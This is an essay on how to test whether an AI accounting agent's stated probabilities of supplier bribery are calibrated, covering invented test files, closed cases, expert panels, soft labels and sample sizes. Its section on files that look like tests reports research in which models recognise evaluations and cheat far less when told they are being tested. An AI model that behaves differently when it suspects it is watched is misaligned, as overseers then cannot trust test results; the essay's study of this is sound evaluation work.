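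If the makers state all of this, they are mostly testing arithmetic. Dai and colleagues make this point about BLInD, an earlier benchmark that gives the model some probabilities and asks it to calculate another. If the makers provide solved examples instead, they test whether the agent can learn from experience, but 25 examples would include only about three files with both signs. All three would involve bribery 73 percent of the time if the true rate for such files were 90 percent, and 34 percent of the time if it were 70 percent, so an agent that said 80 percent after seeing them would not be making a mistake.

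Makers could also withhold their invented numbers and let the agent rely on what it knows about real firms. Then 90 percent is the right answer only if those numbers happen to be true of real firms.

### Invented numbers and invented law

The most obvious objection is that the suite's makers chose the probabilities themselves. If 30 percent of real honest firms lack paperwork, not the 15 percent assumed in the suite, the correct probability of wrongdoing for a file with both signs is 82 percent. An agent could match the suite perfectly and still be 8 points too high on real files.

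The suite can still show whether the agent uses its information properly. If makers produce a second version that includes the 30 percent figure, the agent's answer should fall from 90 to 82 percent, and it should fall much further when they lower the base rate. An agent that says 90 percent in every version is reacting to the suspicious tone of the file and ignoring the numbers. Makers could also take some of the numbers from random audits, but then they would have to pay for the audits the suite was meant to replace.

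The legal step is harder to test with invented cases. In the suite, the makers decide whether a firm "bribes" by setting a hidden variable, and no court or lawyer is involved. They can add legal doubt as another hidden factor. For example, they might decide that the law covers a payment to an official's brother with probability 0.85, which lowers the right answer for a file with both signs from 90 to about 77 percent. This would test whether the agent includes its legal doubt in the final figure, but not whether 0.85 is a sensible view of the statute. A suite with fixed rules is a much fairer test of whether a payment breaches a written policy, because there the rule is the standard.

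Asking a language model to write the legal cases does not solve the problem, as Nguyen, Pham and Sun (2025) inadvertently show in *AUTOLAW*. GPT-3.5 wrote 1,000 short scenarios in which somebody breaks a Singaporean regulation, for example by eating on a train, and four models detected between 76 and 97 percent of the violations. When GPT-3.5 rewrote the scenarios to make the violations harder to spot, the detection rates fell to between 3 and 52 percent.

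The recorded answer stayed "yes" throughout. In one rewritten scenario, a driver parks in a space for season-ticket holders but can't display a valid ticket because their wallet was stolen. The recorded offense is parking there without possessing a ticket. A lawyer might well argue that the rule isn't aimed at someone who has bought a ticket. Making violations subtler also makes them more doubtful, so some of the models' apparent mistakes may be errors in the answer key. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that each of their scenarios concerns one clearly defined offense, while real cases often involve several regulations and details that even experts find hard to assess.

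### Guilty files that sound guilty

Invented files can also give away the answer through their style. Most of the AUTOLAW tests contained only violations, so a model that always said "yes" would have scored perfectly on them. In one experiment, on whether extra training improved detection, Nguyen and colleagues added an equal number of innocent items from DROP, a reading-comprehension dataset based on Wikipedia. One of these passages describes an American football game between Detroit and Tampa Bay.

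A model could separate the two groups by whether the text was about sport, without using any Singaporean law. If it gave 95 percent to every regulatory scenario and 5 percent to every DROP passage, its Brier score would be 0.0025, which is nearly perfect. That score would not measure how the model would assess an innocent commuter.

Innocent files should therefore come from the same source as guilty ones and differ only in the evidence. Sharma and colleagues check for this kind of leak by giving a model only part of each item, such as the text without the answer options. If the model beats simple guessing by more than 10 points, they flag the set. In a similar check for the accounting suite, a reader could see only each file's length, names and formatting, and try to guess which firms bribe.

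A program that uses one fixed phrase per fact avoids adding unintended evidence, but its memos read like forms. Real folders contain jokes, typing errors and half-finished conversations. A language model could write more natural files, but if it is told that the firm is guilty, it may add a nervous email that the probabilities don't account for.

Even a model that sees only the visible facts may describe them vaguely. Suppose it writes "fees were on the high side" for every firm with inflated prices and for half of the firms without them. In a file with missing work, that phrase supports a probability of 69 percent, not 90. The makers could calculate this only if they knew how often the model used the phrase. Dai and colleagues think richer prose is worth trying next, but it would still have to meet both of their conditions.

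### Files that look like tests

Many current models can tell an invented situation from a real one. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked questions such as whether the conversation served a practical purpose or measured the model's performance. For a randomly chosen pair of one test transcript and one real one, the models rated the test transcript as more test-like 76 to 89 percent of the time, depending on the model. Guessing would give 50 percent. Within each company's range of models, the newest did best.

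Asking models directly whether they are being tested probably overstates how often they think about it unprompted. Anthropic looked for unprompted awareness of testing in Claude Mythos Preview, a model it announced in April 2026, by translating the model's internal activity into words. It found signs of this awareness in 7.6 percent of the model's turns in simulated audits, mostly without any mention in the model's writing, and in roughly 0.3 percent of about 2,700 turns of real coding work. Rates were particularly high in some scenarios, including those where an agent comes across unethical or dangerous information during an apparently harmless task. The accounting agent's suite would consist entirely of such scenarios.

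Evidence on whether this awareness changes behavior is mixed. Anthropic saw no obvious difference in Mythos Preview's scores on the scenarios where awareness was high. When it suppressed the internal signals of awareness in an earlier version of the model, cooperation with misuse rose modestly and most other behavior barely changed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or deleting remarks about being tested had at most small effects on open-weight models' answers, but also another in which similar edits changed how often models acted covertly.

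A newer model, Fable 5.2, reacted much more strongly to being told it was in a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude models a task that tempts them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the environment was "part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour". The line cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34 to 7 percent, while Fable 5.1's rate barely changed, going from 57 to 53 percent. Peralice calls these results, which come from a single environment, tentative. According to *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026), one outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment because the model mentioned too often that it was being tested.

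These experiments concern conduct, and none measured how noticing a test affects a stated probability. There is reason to expect an effect, because tests about bribery tend to contain a lot of it. An agent that recognizes an invented file might assume that half of such firms are guilty, and the same two signs would then lead it to 97 percent. The reasoning is sound given that assumption, but we can learn little from the figure about what the agent would say in a real office.

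Stating the base rate in the file removes most of this temptation. Testers can also give the agent the same file with and without a line saying that it is a test, as peralice did, and see whether its stated probability changes. A company could place a few invented suppliers among its real ones, so that the surroundings are authentic. This might also deceive compliance staff, so someone would have to intercept any report the agent sent.

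### Real cases with the outcome removed

Closed cases avoid many of these problems. A company could take old supplier files in which investigators reached a conclusion, remove the conclusion and ask the agent for the probability of wrongdoing. The facts and the prose would be real, and the label would come from people who applied the actual law or policy.

But the answer may already be in the agent's training data. According to Anthropic, the training data of Claude Fable 5.1 runs to June 2026, so it may include coverage of any bribery case that newspapers reported before then. Changing the names helps little if the sums, dates and places still identify the case. A company testing this model on published cases at the end of 2026 could safely use only those that first became public after June.

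People who test forecasting face the same limit. Sharma and colleagues mention KalshiBench, a set of prediction-market questions whose answers became known only after the tested models were trained. Its maker found the models systematically overconfident. Internal investigations that a company never published are safer test cases if the agent can't find the reports on the company's servers.

Hindsight is a subtler problem, because people add to a file once they suspect something. Nguyen and colleagues collected 58 real cases from Singapore newspapers. Most of the models they tried detected more than 80 percent of the violations, and combinations of models detected 98 to 100 percent. But the researchers found that the articles often described the violation openly, such as a man vaping on a train, and often mentioned that officers had issued a fine. Deleting a verdict from the end of a document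 does not remove these clues. Similar clues in a company's files might include a lawyer's letter, interview notes or a folder called "Investigation".

An editor who knows how the case ended will have trouble judging which clues to delete, so it is safer to use a cutoff date. The company can restore the files from a backup as they were the day before anyone reported a suspicion, and give the agent only those. This also removes later evidence of innocence, such as an invoice that cleared the consultancy, so the agent faces the same uncertainty it would have faced at the time.

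Even then, closed cases bring back the problem of selective labels, because their evidence is real but only some of the files have answers. Invented suites have an answer for every file but use made-up frequencies. A careful tester would use both and look for errors that appear in each.

### What a pass or a fail shows

If the agent has all the numbers for the two signs and still says 99 percent when the right answer is 90, it would probably do no better with a real file, where nobody supplies the numbers and the evidence is messier. Before concluding this, testers need to rule out faults in the test suite, such as an ambiguous phrase or a leaked answer, and check that the agent did not reject the stated base rate as unrealistic. If none of these explains the error, the company should not rely on the agent's probability to decide who hears about a suspicion.

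A pass on one version of the suite could be luck. In the TypedBench tests, Jev's accuracy on one priority rule varied by 24 percentage points depending on how the testers worded it. The agent should pass with several wordings and several sets of numbers before anyone gives the result much weight.

A solid pass shows that the agent can combine the evidence correctly when given the right frequencies, but not that it knows the frequencies among real firms. Suppose two agents pass every version. When the frequencies aren't supplied, one believes that 15 percent of honest consultancies leave no trace of their work, while the other believes that 45 percent do. If they agree on everything else, the first will say 90 percent about the eleven payments and the second will say 75. Under the company's rule, only the first may write to the compliance office without asking the manager, but the suite provides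 no evidence that its estimate is more accurate.

The company can partly settle that disagreement without finding any bribes. If about one firm in 50 pays bribes, nearly all suppliers are honest, so the share of all consultancies without any trace of work will be close to the share among honest ones. With the first agent's figures, the overall share would be 16.5 percent, compared with 15 percent among honest firms. A clerk could estimate the overall share by checking a random sample of a few hundred consultancy files. The share among bribing firms is much harder to measure, because that requires a group of firms known to have paid bribes, and those caught may be the ones that kept the worst records.

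## Expert panels as a substitute for the truth

A company that has real supplier files but doesn't know the right answers for them can ask a group of experts, called an *adjudication panel*, to judge each file. Testers then use the panel's verdicts as labels for scoring the agent. Unlike the files in an invented suite, these files are real, but their labels are only the experts' opinions.

Medical researchers have used expert panels since at least 1990, because most illnesses have no single error-free test. For example, a researcher evaluating a new blood test for heart failure asks a few specialists to read each patient's history, scans and other results and decide who had heart failure. The researcher then counts how often the blood test matches their decisions.

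### Two reviews of medical panels

Bertens, Broekhuizen and colleagues (2013), in *Use of Expert Panels to Define the Reference Standard in Diagnostic Research*, examined 81 diagnostic studies that used expert panels. Of the 63 that gave the panel's size, 29 used two experts and 18 used three, and the largest panel had nine. Bertens and colleagues thought these panels were small, since researchers set up panels because the diagnosis is difficult. Panels reached their verdicts in a joint meeting in 51 studies and by combining separate judgments in 17. Only 29 of the 81 studies explained what happened when the experts disagreed, and 67 left out at least one detail needed to repeat the procedure.

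*Expert panel as reference standard procedure in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Kellerhuis, Jenniskens and colleagues, 2025) reviews 318 studies published between 2012 and 2022 that used expert panels to establish the correct diagnosis. The panels worked in several ways and most often had three experts. In 31 percent of the studies, the test under evaluation was software, such as an AI model, so panels already provide the labels for many medical AI systems.

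| How the panel decided | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| Experts judged separately, and a rule such as majority vote combined their verdicts | 33% |
| Experts discussed every case together | 27% |
| Experts judged separately, then discussed the cases that divided them | 11% |
| Experts judged separately, and another expert settled the disputed cases | 8% |
| Unclear or not reported | 21% |

Only 5 percent of the studies recorded how sure the experts were, so the rest gave the same label to a patient whose diagnosis was obvious and to one whose diagnosis barely convinced the panel.

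Panels are more consistent on some questions than on others. In *Adverse event detection by medical record review is reproducible*, a hospital committee reviewed the records of patients who had died, then reviewed them again. The two rounds agreed well on whether medical care had harmed the patient, but only fairly on whether anyone could have prevented the harm. In *The prevalence of potentially preventable deaths in an acute care hospital*, doctors rated from 0 to 100 how preventable each death was. Differences between the cases explained only about 14 percent of the variation in single ratings, a reliability of 0.14. Averaging four doctors' ratings reportedly raised the reliability to 0.68, but the usual formula for averaging raters gives only about 0.39, so the 0.14 and 0.68 may come from different methods.

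In the accounting agent's case, whether the consultancy did any work resembles the question of harm, and whether a manager meant to influence the official resembles the question of blame. A panel's labels are likely to be less reliable on the manager's intent than on whether the work was done.

### A panel for supplier files

The medical reviews offer options and warnings more than a settled procedure, but a company could build a reasonable protocol from them. The panel might have five members: a forensic accountant, a lawyer who has prosecuted bribery, another who has defended people accused of it, a buyer who knows what consultancies normally deliver, and an auditor from another company. An odd number avoids ties if the panel has to vote. The same five should judge every file, so that labels don't differ because the members changed.

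Someone independent of the managers whose payments are in the files should choose and pay the panel. *Improving Criminal Responsibility Determinations Using Structured Professional Judgment* describes research by Murrie and colleagues on "adversarial allegiance", the tendency of forensic experts to lean toward the side that hired them. According to *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, field studies of real cases cannot show whether being hired changes the experts or lawyers pick experts who already lean their way. Asking candidates whether they are impartial won't help much, because forensic evaluators tend to see bias more readily in their colleagues than in themselves. Choosing lawyers from both sides at least makes it less likely that every panelist leans the same way.

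The panel also needs a precise question, because the experts may otherwise apply different standards of wrongdoing. The company could ask for separate probabilities that the consultancy did no work, that somebody meant to influence the official, and that a local court would convict on those facts.

Each expert should read the file alone and write down these probabilities before speaking to the others. *Missing values and inconclusive results in diagnostic studies* warns that "strong personalities" can sway consensus meetings. Discussion is still useful afterwards, since one expert may have overlooked an invoice that another noticed. The experts can then privately write a second set of figures, and the company should keep both sets.

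Nobody on the panel should see the AI's number before giving an opinion, for the same reason that an investigator shouldn't. Medical researchers use the term *incorporation bias* for the error of letting the result of the test being evaluated influence the label. In 18 percent of the studies that Kellerhuis and colleagues reviewed, the panel saw that result. The reviewers recommend withholding it, but acknowledge that an expert with less information may make a worse diagnosis. Bertens and colleagues describe a compromise used in two studies, in which the panel decides first without the result, then again with it. If a supplier panel moved from 60 to 80 percent on learning the agent's figure, the company would know how strongly the figure had influenced the panel and could still use the 60 as the label.

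Even if the number is hidden, a summary written by the agent can convey its opinion to the panel, for example by mentioning the official's brother in the first line and leaving out a friendly email about a site visit. Almost all the panels in the earlier review worked from paper summaries, and only nine studies also gave them original material such as X-ray images. A supplier panel should have the invoices and emails themselves, or a summary by someone who doesn't know what the agent concluded. As with investigators, some of the files should be ones that the agent rated low.

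Kellerhuis and colleagues strongly advise against discarding the files on which the panel disagrees, because removing the hard cases makes a test look more accurate. Suppose the agent gives each of 100 files a 90 percent probability of bribery. The panel agrees on 80 of them, finding bribery in 76, and splits evenly over the other 20. If testers drop those 20, the observed share of bribery is 95 percent and the agent looks too cautious. If they count each of the 20 as half a case, the share is 86 percent and the agent looks overconfident.

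A company can also test how repeatable the panel's judgments are. In *Eustachian tube dysfunction*, a study of an ear condition, six experts formed two panels of three and divided the patients between them, except for 20 patients whom both panels assessed. The company could likewise give the same 20 supplier files to two panels. If the panels often disagree, a mismatch between the agent and either panel is weak evidence that the agent is wrong.

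### The agent's file or a fuller one

Like the agent, a panel that reads only the agent's file can't hear the telephone calls or open the locked folder. If the panel says 60 percent and the agent says 90, at least one of them has weighed the evidence badly, but the panel's figure is only another judgment of the same evidence. The panel and the agent may also share a mistake. If both assume that honest consultancies leave paperwork, they will agree about the eleven payments and may both be wrong.

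This arrangement is cheap, and it allows a file-by-file comparison because the panel and the agent estimate the same thing from the same evidence. It is a reasonable way to find out whether the agent reads documents as competent people would.

A panel can get nearer to the truth with a fuller file. Investigators could interview the consultant, ask for bank statements and wait a year to see what emerges, giving the panel evidence that the agent never had. In *Diagnostic accuracy of evaluation of suspected syncope in the emergency department*, a study of patients who had fainted, three specialists from outside the research team judged the unclear cases after reviewing everything doctors had learned during long-term follow-up. In the bribery case, a fuller file might contain the client's notes of six telephone consultations, which would change everyone's mind.

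Testers have to compare these verdicts with the agent's figures by group, not file by file. Write X for what the agent saw and Z for the extra evidence. If the panel's probabilities are correct given both, then

average of P(Y = 1 | X, Z) over the cases with evidence X = P(Y = 1 | X)

Suppose the agent gives each of ten files a 90 percent probability of wrongdoing. A panel that also sees the telephone calls gives nine of the files 99 percent and the tenth 9 percent. The panel's average is (9 × 0.99 + 0.09) / 10 = 0.90, so the agent was calibrated for the group, even though it was far from the panel on the tenth file. A score computed file by file would penalize the agent for not having the telephone calls.

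Investigators must gather the extra evidence in the same way for every file, whatever the agent concluded. Bertens and colleagues warn that follow-up information is often missing, and seldom missing at random. If the company follows up only the consultants that the agent accused, the problem of selective labels returns. Fuller files are also expensive. One option is to have the panel judge many files as the agent saw them, then judge a smaller random subset again with the extra evidence. This would show how much the extra evidence usually changes the panel's judgments.

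### Ten votes to nil

Suppose ten experts read the same file, and each is 70 percent sure that it shows bribery. If the company asks whether bribery is more likely than not, all ten vote yes, but if it asks whether they are sure enough to convict, all ten may vote no. Neither vote reveals that everyone's probability was 70 percent, because a vote share measures how many experts are above some threshold, not how far above it they are.

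Researchers sometimes turn expert votes into probabilities. *The effect of uncertainty in patient classification on diagnostic performance estimations* describes a method in which three clinicians each say whether a patient has a systemic infection. "Yes" counts as 1, "indeterminate" as 0.5 and "no" as 0, and the average becomes the patient's probability of infection. If all three clinicians were 70 percent sure and answered "yes", the method would give a probability of 100 percent.

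Ten experts who each put the probability of bribery at 70 percent could together justify a much higher figure, but only if each had separate evidence. If half of all such files involved bribery and each expert had reached 70 percent from a different, unrelated clue, the ten clues together would make bribery over 99.9 percent likely. Experts who have all read the same invoices share one set of clues, so their agreement adds little.

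A *soft label* records how expert opinion was divided instead of giving a single yes or no. A majority label loses this information, because a three-to-two split and a unanimous verdict get the same label. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) studied 9,553 abusive Instagram comments, each rated for severity by five people. All five chose the same level for only 4.1 percent of the comments.

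A soft label can be either the share of experts who vote yes or the mean of the probabilities they state. Suppose seven of ten experts vote that a file shows bribery. Their stated probabilities average 0.9, and those of the three who vote no average 0.4. The vote share is then 0.7, and the mean probability is 0.75. If the agent's stated probability is 0.9, its squared error is 0.04 against the vote share and 0.0225 against the mean probability.

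| Label | Value | Squared error of 0.9 | Stated probability with the lowest error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 1 | 0.01 | 100% |
| Share of votes | 0.7 | 0.04 | 70% |
| Mean probability | 0.75 | 0.0225 | 75% |

Saying 99 percent would improve the agent's score under the majority label but worsen it under the other two. For an agent whose threshold is 90 percent, the choice of label can determine whether testers tell it to be bolder or more careful.

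The mean probability is the most suitable of the three because only it uses how sure each expert was. Leznik (2026) proposes a calibration measure for labels that are probabilities in *Soft Mean Expected Calibration Error (SMECE)*. Testers group the cases by stated probability as usual, but compare each group's average stated probability with its average label instead of its share of yes answers. In one of Leznik's simulations, a model that always gave exactly the right probability had an error of zero on this measure and 0.115 on the standard one, however many cases the test included.

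The standard measure failed because the simulation rounded each correct probability to a yes or no, as a majority vote does. If the labels had been real outcomes, the correct model's error would have shrunk toward zero as cases accumulated, as Leznik acknowledges.

Leznik also argues that a probabilistic label has no yes-or-no truth behind it. That may be so for a disputed legal question with no settled answer, where expert opinion could be the best available standard. But whether the consultancy gave any advice is a question of fact that an audit might settle, and the panel's 75 percent is only a substitute for that answer.

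### Scoring against the majority

Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2022), in *Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree*, argue that testers should not measure calibration against majority labels where people genuinely disagree. They imagine an ideal forecaster that knows exactly how the human votes were divided on every item. Its top answer always matches the majority's, so its accuracy is 100 percent. But where people are divided 70 to 30, its confidence is only 70 percent, so it scores as badly underconfident on the standard measure. To score as calibrated, it would have to report 100 percent confidence, which would hide the disagreement.

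Baan and colleagues showed this on data in which people judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The items came from earlier collections in which at most three of five annotators had agreed, and 100 new people judged each one. The ideal forecaster had a calibration error of 0.25, where zero is perfect, against 0.14 for RoBERTa, a language model trained for the task. They then applied *temperature scaling*, a common correction that divides all of a model's internal scores by one number to make it more or less confident. RoBERTa's calibration error fell from 0.14 to 0.03, but the average distance between its probabilities and the human votes fell only from 0.26 to 0.22.

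One recommended check is to compare the agent's stated probability with the panel's vote share on each item. For a yes-or-no question, the error is the difference between the two, so an agent that gives a probability of 90 percent for a file with seven yes votes out of ten is off by 20 points. This requires many votes per item. If 70 percent of all qualified lawyers would call a payment bribery, a randomly chosen panel of five would be unanimous for bribery about 17 percent of the time, and the agent's correct 70 percent would then look 30 points too low.

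Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, studied what happens when developers use majority labels to correct a model, not just to score it. They began with an artificial example of three groups of points, two of them clear and one that divided annotators 70 to 30. Temperature scaling with majority labels made the model more confident about the points that divided annotators. The model's error against the majority fell from 3.25 to 1.11 percent, but its error against the annotators' actual split rose from 6.26 to 9.64 percent.

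They then compared correction methods on two collections of skin-condition images, a collection of small photographs with about 51 human labels each, and the sentence data with 100 judgments per item. For one model on each of the last two datasets, the table shows the error, measured against the annotators' split, after temperature scaling with three kinds of label.

| Labels used for the correction | Photographs | Sentence pairs |
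|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 4.29% | 10.55% |
| Full split of votes | 1.51% | 3.22% |
| One randomly chosen annotator per item | 1.45% | 2.82% |

A single annotator per item worked as well as the whole crowd, because randomly chosen individual votes average out to the vote share over thousands of items. A company could likewise give each file to one randomly chosen panelist and use the time saved to review more files. It should ask for a probability instead of a vote, since ten experts who are each 70 percent sure of wrongdoing would all vote yes. However, it would not see which files divide the experts, and it would have far fewer files than the 5,000 photographs on which Tao and colleagues fitted their correction.

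Two features of the study limit what it shows about wrongdoing. The dermatologists' disagreements were simulated, using typical rates of confusion between skin conditions. Tao and colleagues also use a randomly chosen annotator's answer as the "true label". That may be a fair standard for a blurred photograph of an animal, but for the eleven payments the "true label" would be the opinion of a randomly chosen lawyer, who doesn't know about the telephone calls either.

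### How closely legal experts agree

A panel's labels can be no better than the experts' judgment, and legal experts agree only moderately even under favorable conditions. *LEXAM* (Fan, Ni and colleagues, 2025) is a test for AI models built from 340 law exams at the University of Zurich. To check their grading, the researchers had three people with Swiss law degrees and doctoral training independently score the same 50 answers from 0 to 10. The graders largely agreed on which answers were better, with an average correlation of 0.70, but their scores differed by an average of 1.95 points. Their weighted kappa, a measure of agreement beyond what chance would produce, was 0.49, where 1 is perfect.

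The two-point gap in exam grading can't be converted directly into a 20-point gap in the probabilities a panel would give a supplier. Exam questions state the facts, and the graders had similar training. A bribery panel would have to infer facts and motives, and its members would come from different professions, so they could easily disagree more. In the French annotation study, trained lawyers often disagreed even with the facts in front of them.

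*How Do LLMs Understand Legal Philosophy?* (Zheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found a similar level of agreement. Three law-trained annotators answered 14 questions about the legal philosophy behind each of 220 US Supreme Court opinions. Pairs of annotators gave the same answer 69 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.47. Zheng and colleagues kept all three answers to every question instead of settling on one, and a supplier panel should likewise keep each member's probability.

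### Who checks the panel

The panel's 75 percent is also a stated probability, so its calibration needs checking. A second panel could check the first, but its own calibration would then need checking. Testing the experts on some questions whose answers are known avoids this problem.

The risk analyst Roger Cooke built a method called the Classical Model on this idea. Engineers and scientists have used it to estimate things like volcanic hazards and sea level rise. Before the experts answer the real questions, they answer *seed questions*, whose answers the organizer knows but they don't. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure, judging that there is a 5 percent chance the truth is below the low figure and a 5 percent chance it is above the high one.

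Suppose the company has checked a random sample of its suppliers. It could ask its panel 20 questions about them, such as what share of the consultancies left a written report or charged more than the market rate. If an expert judges the uncertainty correctly, the truth should fall below the low figure about once, above the high figure about once, and in each of the two middle ranges about nine times. Cooke's calibration score is the probability of seeing at least as large a departure from this pattern if the expert's ranges were right. If the truth fell outside the range eight times, four on each side, the score would be about 0.006. The method multiplies this score by a second one, which is higher for narrower ranges, to get the expert's weight in the panel's average. Experts whose calibration score is below a cut-off get no weight.

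Such a check is necessary because fewer than a third of the individual experts in 33 applications were statistically accurate, as Colson and Cooke report in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*. In *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, Colson and Cooke (2017) calculated weights for the experts from 80 percent of the seed questions in each of the same 33 studies, then scored the weighted panel on the rest. It beat a panel with equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result that strong would happen by luck about once in a thousand times.

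Part of this advantage came from narrower ranges. On new questions, the weighted panel was less well calibrated than the equally weighted one but more informative, and the overall score is calibration multiplied by informativeness. A company that cares mainly about calibration might therefore prefer equal weights. Critics also doubt the advantage itself. Robert Clemen, who first asked whether it would survive on new questions, found that the weighted panel won 9 of 14 studies, too few to rule out luck. Lin and Cheng later found no significant difference over 40 studies. Colson and Cooke reply that leaving out one question at a time, as these critics did, is biased against the weighted panel. Cooke is defending his own method, but the 2017 test was larger than Clemen's, and its studies were better documented than the early ones.

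*A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020) cites Clemen's suggestion that Cooke's method probably needs more than ten seed questions, and notes that each one takes up the experts' time. The questions also need to be unrelated. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) shows that Cooke's score treats them as independent even when they share a cause. If ten of the 20 questions concern paperwork in a year when the company changed its filing system, one surprise about the new system can make a good expert wrong on all ten. In Calleo's simulations, the score rejected up to 68 percent of perfectly calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5 percent. In three real studies, the 18 to 21 seed questions gave only as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones.

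Dependent questions also make it harder to detect a bias that the whole panel shares. Fraud investigators mostly see files that somebody already suspected, so all of them may expect too much guilt. If every expert errs in the same direction on the seed questions, the cause could be a professional habit or a single unusual year, and only questions about different subjects and years can separate the two. Weighting the experts does not correct a shared bias. If the right probability for a file is 50 percent and the experts' figures run from 80 to 95, every weighted average also lies between 80 and 95. Including members from different professions, such as the defense lawyer and the buyer, protects better against shared bias.

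Seed questions (those with known answers) about paperwork don't test how well an expert judges a manager's intent. The company could add closed cases in which investigators established the truth, but these are likely to be clearer than most. Statistical models can estimate experts' error rates solely from the pattern of agreement among them, but only by making assumptions about how the experts' mistakes are related.

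### AI judges on the panel

Human experts are slow and expensive, so a company may want to replace some of the experts on a panel with language models. There is evidence that these models grade legal work as consistently as people do. Fan and colleagues compared each of their three experts with an AI judge to see whose score was closer to the average of the other two experts' scores. The AI judge, which took the lowest score given by three different models, was closer on 36, 34 and 37 of the 50 answers in the three comparisons. Zheng and colleagues likewise found that leading models agreed with human annotators about as often as the annotators agreed with each other.

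However, agreement with people is a limited test, because a judge that stays close to typical opinion will do well in Fan and colleagues' comparison even if that opinion is wrong. Their judge also had advantages that a supplier panel would lack. It had professors' model answers to the exams, and two legally trained researchers had refined its instructions on sample questions.

Panels of AI judges may also understate disagreement. Zheng and colleagues gave ten models the facts and main legal question from 110 Supreme Court cases that each had a dissenting opinion. On average, the models agreed with the Court's majority 91 percent of the time. They may have remembered the rulings or found the majority's view more convincing. Either way, a panel of ten such models could vote almost unanimously on a question that divided the justices, and its soft label would make a disputed legal point look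 settled.

The greatest danger is that the judge shares the agent's mistakes. Fan and colleagues describe self-bias and family bias, in which a model grades its own answers, or those of related models, too generously. If something in its training data leads the agent to overestimate how often honest consultancies leave paperwork, a judge trained on similar data may well do the same and confirm the agent's 90 percent for the same bad reason. Taking the lowest of several models' scores helps against generous grading, but the lowest probability of bribery isn't necessarily the least biased, because an AI judge can also err toward innocence.

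Cooke's method is one way to decide how much weight to give an AI judge. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied it to a panel of language models answering exam questions. The panel was right 85.85 percent of the time with five seed questions (questions whose answers are already known) per subject, and 87.42 percent with fifty. Weighting the models by accuracy alone gave about 85.1 percent in both cases. The gain is small, and a company is unlikely to have fifty resolved questions about supplier bribery.

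A company could still record an AI judge's probability next to the human ones, without averaging it in, and choose a judge from a different developer than the agent's. A large gap between the AI judge and the human experts would be a reason to reread the file. The AI judge should not settle disagreements among the experts, because Fan and colleagues found that AI and human scores differed most on the answers over which the humans disagreed.

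## How many judged cases a test of 90 percent needs

Suppose a panel of experts has judged 50 supplier files to which the accounting agent gave a 90 percent probability of wrongdoing, and has found wrongdoing in 45. That is exactly 90 percent, but with so few files, the true share could be quite different. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 78 to 97 percent, so in the long run between 3 and 22 of every 100 reports sent under the company's rule could be false.

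The lower end of the interval is the true share at which 45 or more out of 50 would occur only 2.5 percent of the time. The upper end is the share at which 45 or fewer would be equally rare. This is the "exact" method in *Confidence intervals*, part of a statistics handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Despite its name, it is no more accurate than the common alternative, Wilson's method, which gives 79 to 96 percent here.

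Many companies could not collect even 50 such files. If a company has 1,000 supplier files and the agent rates one in fifty at 90 percent, the panel has 20 to judge. If it found wrongdoing in 18 of them, the interval would run from 68 to 99 percent.

### Telling 90 from 80

The number of files needed depends on which error the company wants to rule out. Suppose the managers would withdraw the agent's permission to report if only 80 percent of its 90 percent ratings were right, because a fifth of its reports would then be false. By convention, testers often accept a 5 percent risk of passing an agent that is right 80 percent of the time and a 20 percent risk of failing one that is right 90 percent of the time. The 20 percent risk corresponds to 80 percent power. The test is one-sided, since only overconfidence counts against the agent.

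The formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required* then gives the number of files:

n = ((1.645 × √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀))²

Here p₀ is the share to rule out, 0.8, and p₁ is the share the agent claims, 0.9. The constants 1.645 and 0.842 are the normal distribution's values for the 5 and 20 percent risks. The test needs ((1.645 × 0.4 + 0.842 × 0.3) / 0.1)² ≈ 83 files.

The agent passes if the panel finds wrongdoing in at least 73 of the 83 files. An agent that is right 80 percent of the time would have about a 4 percent chance of passing, and a calibrated agent about a 79 percent chance. With only 50 files, the pass mark would be 45, and a calibrated agent would have a 38 percent chance of failing.

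Smaller errors take far more files to rule out.

| True share to rule out, if the agent says 90% | Files needed (about) |
|---|---|
| 70% | 25 |
| 80% | 83 |
| 85% | 282 |
| 88% | 1,548 |

Telling 99 percent from 95 takes about 122 files, fewer than the 424 needed for the same four-point gap between 90 and 86, because a share close to 100 percent varies less by chance. All these figures are approximations. NIST also gives a correction that adds one divided by the gap, which would raise 83 files to 93.

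The managers could instead presume that the agent is calibrated and ask the panel to prove otherwise. With the same two risks reversed, about 69 files would be enough to catch an agent whose true share is 80 percent. But if the panel judged only 20 files, it would catch such an agent much less often, so the agent would benefit from the lack of evidence. For an agent that may go behind a manager's back, it seems safer to require evidence that the agent is calibrated.

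### One wrong label in ten

So far we have assumed that the panel makes no mistakes. Suppose instead that it gets one file in ten wrong at random, whether or not the file contains wrongdoing. Among 100 files that a calibrated agent rated at 90 percent, the panel would on average correctly label 81 of the 90 guilty ones and wrongly accuse 1 of the 10 innocent ones. It would find wrongdoing in 82 percent of the files, so the calibrated agent would look overconfident.

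Errors like these pull the share of files labeled as wrongdoing toward 50 percent. If the agent is calibrated, the panel would find wrongdoing in 18 percent of the files the agent rates at 10 percent, and in 50 percent of those it rates at 50 percent. Even if every file the agent rated at 90 percent involved wrongdoing, the panel would label only 90 percent of them that way. If the managers ignored the panel's errors and kept the pass mark of 73 out of 83, a calibrated agent would pass about 10 percent of the time.

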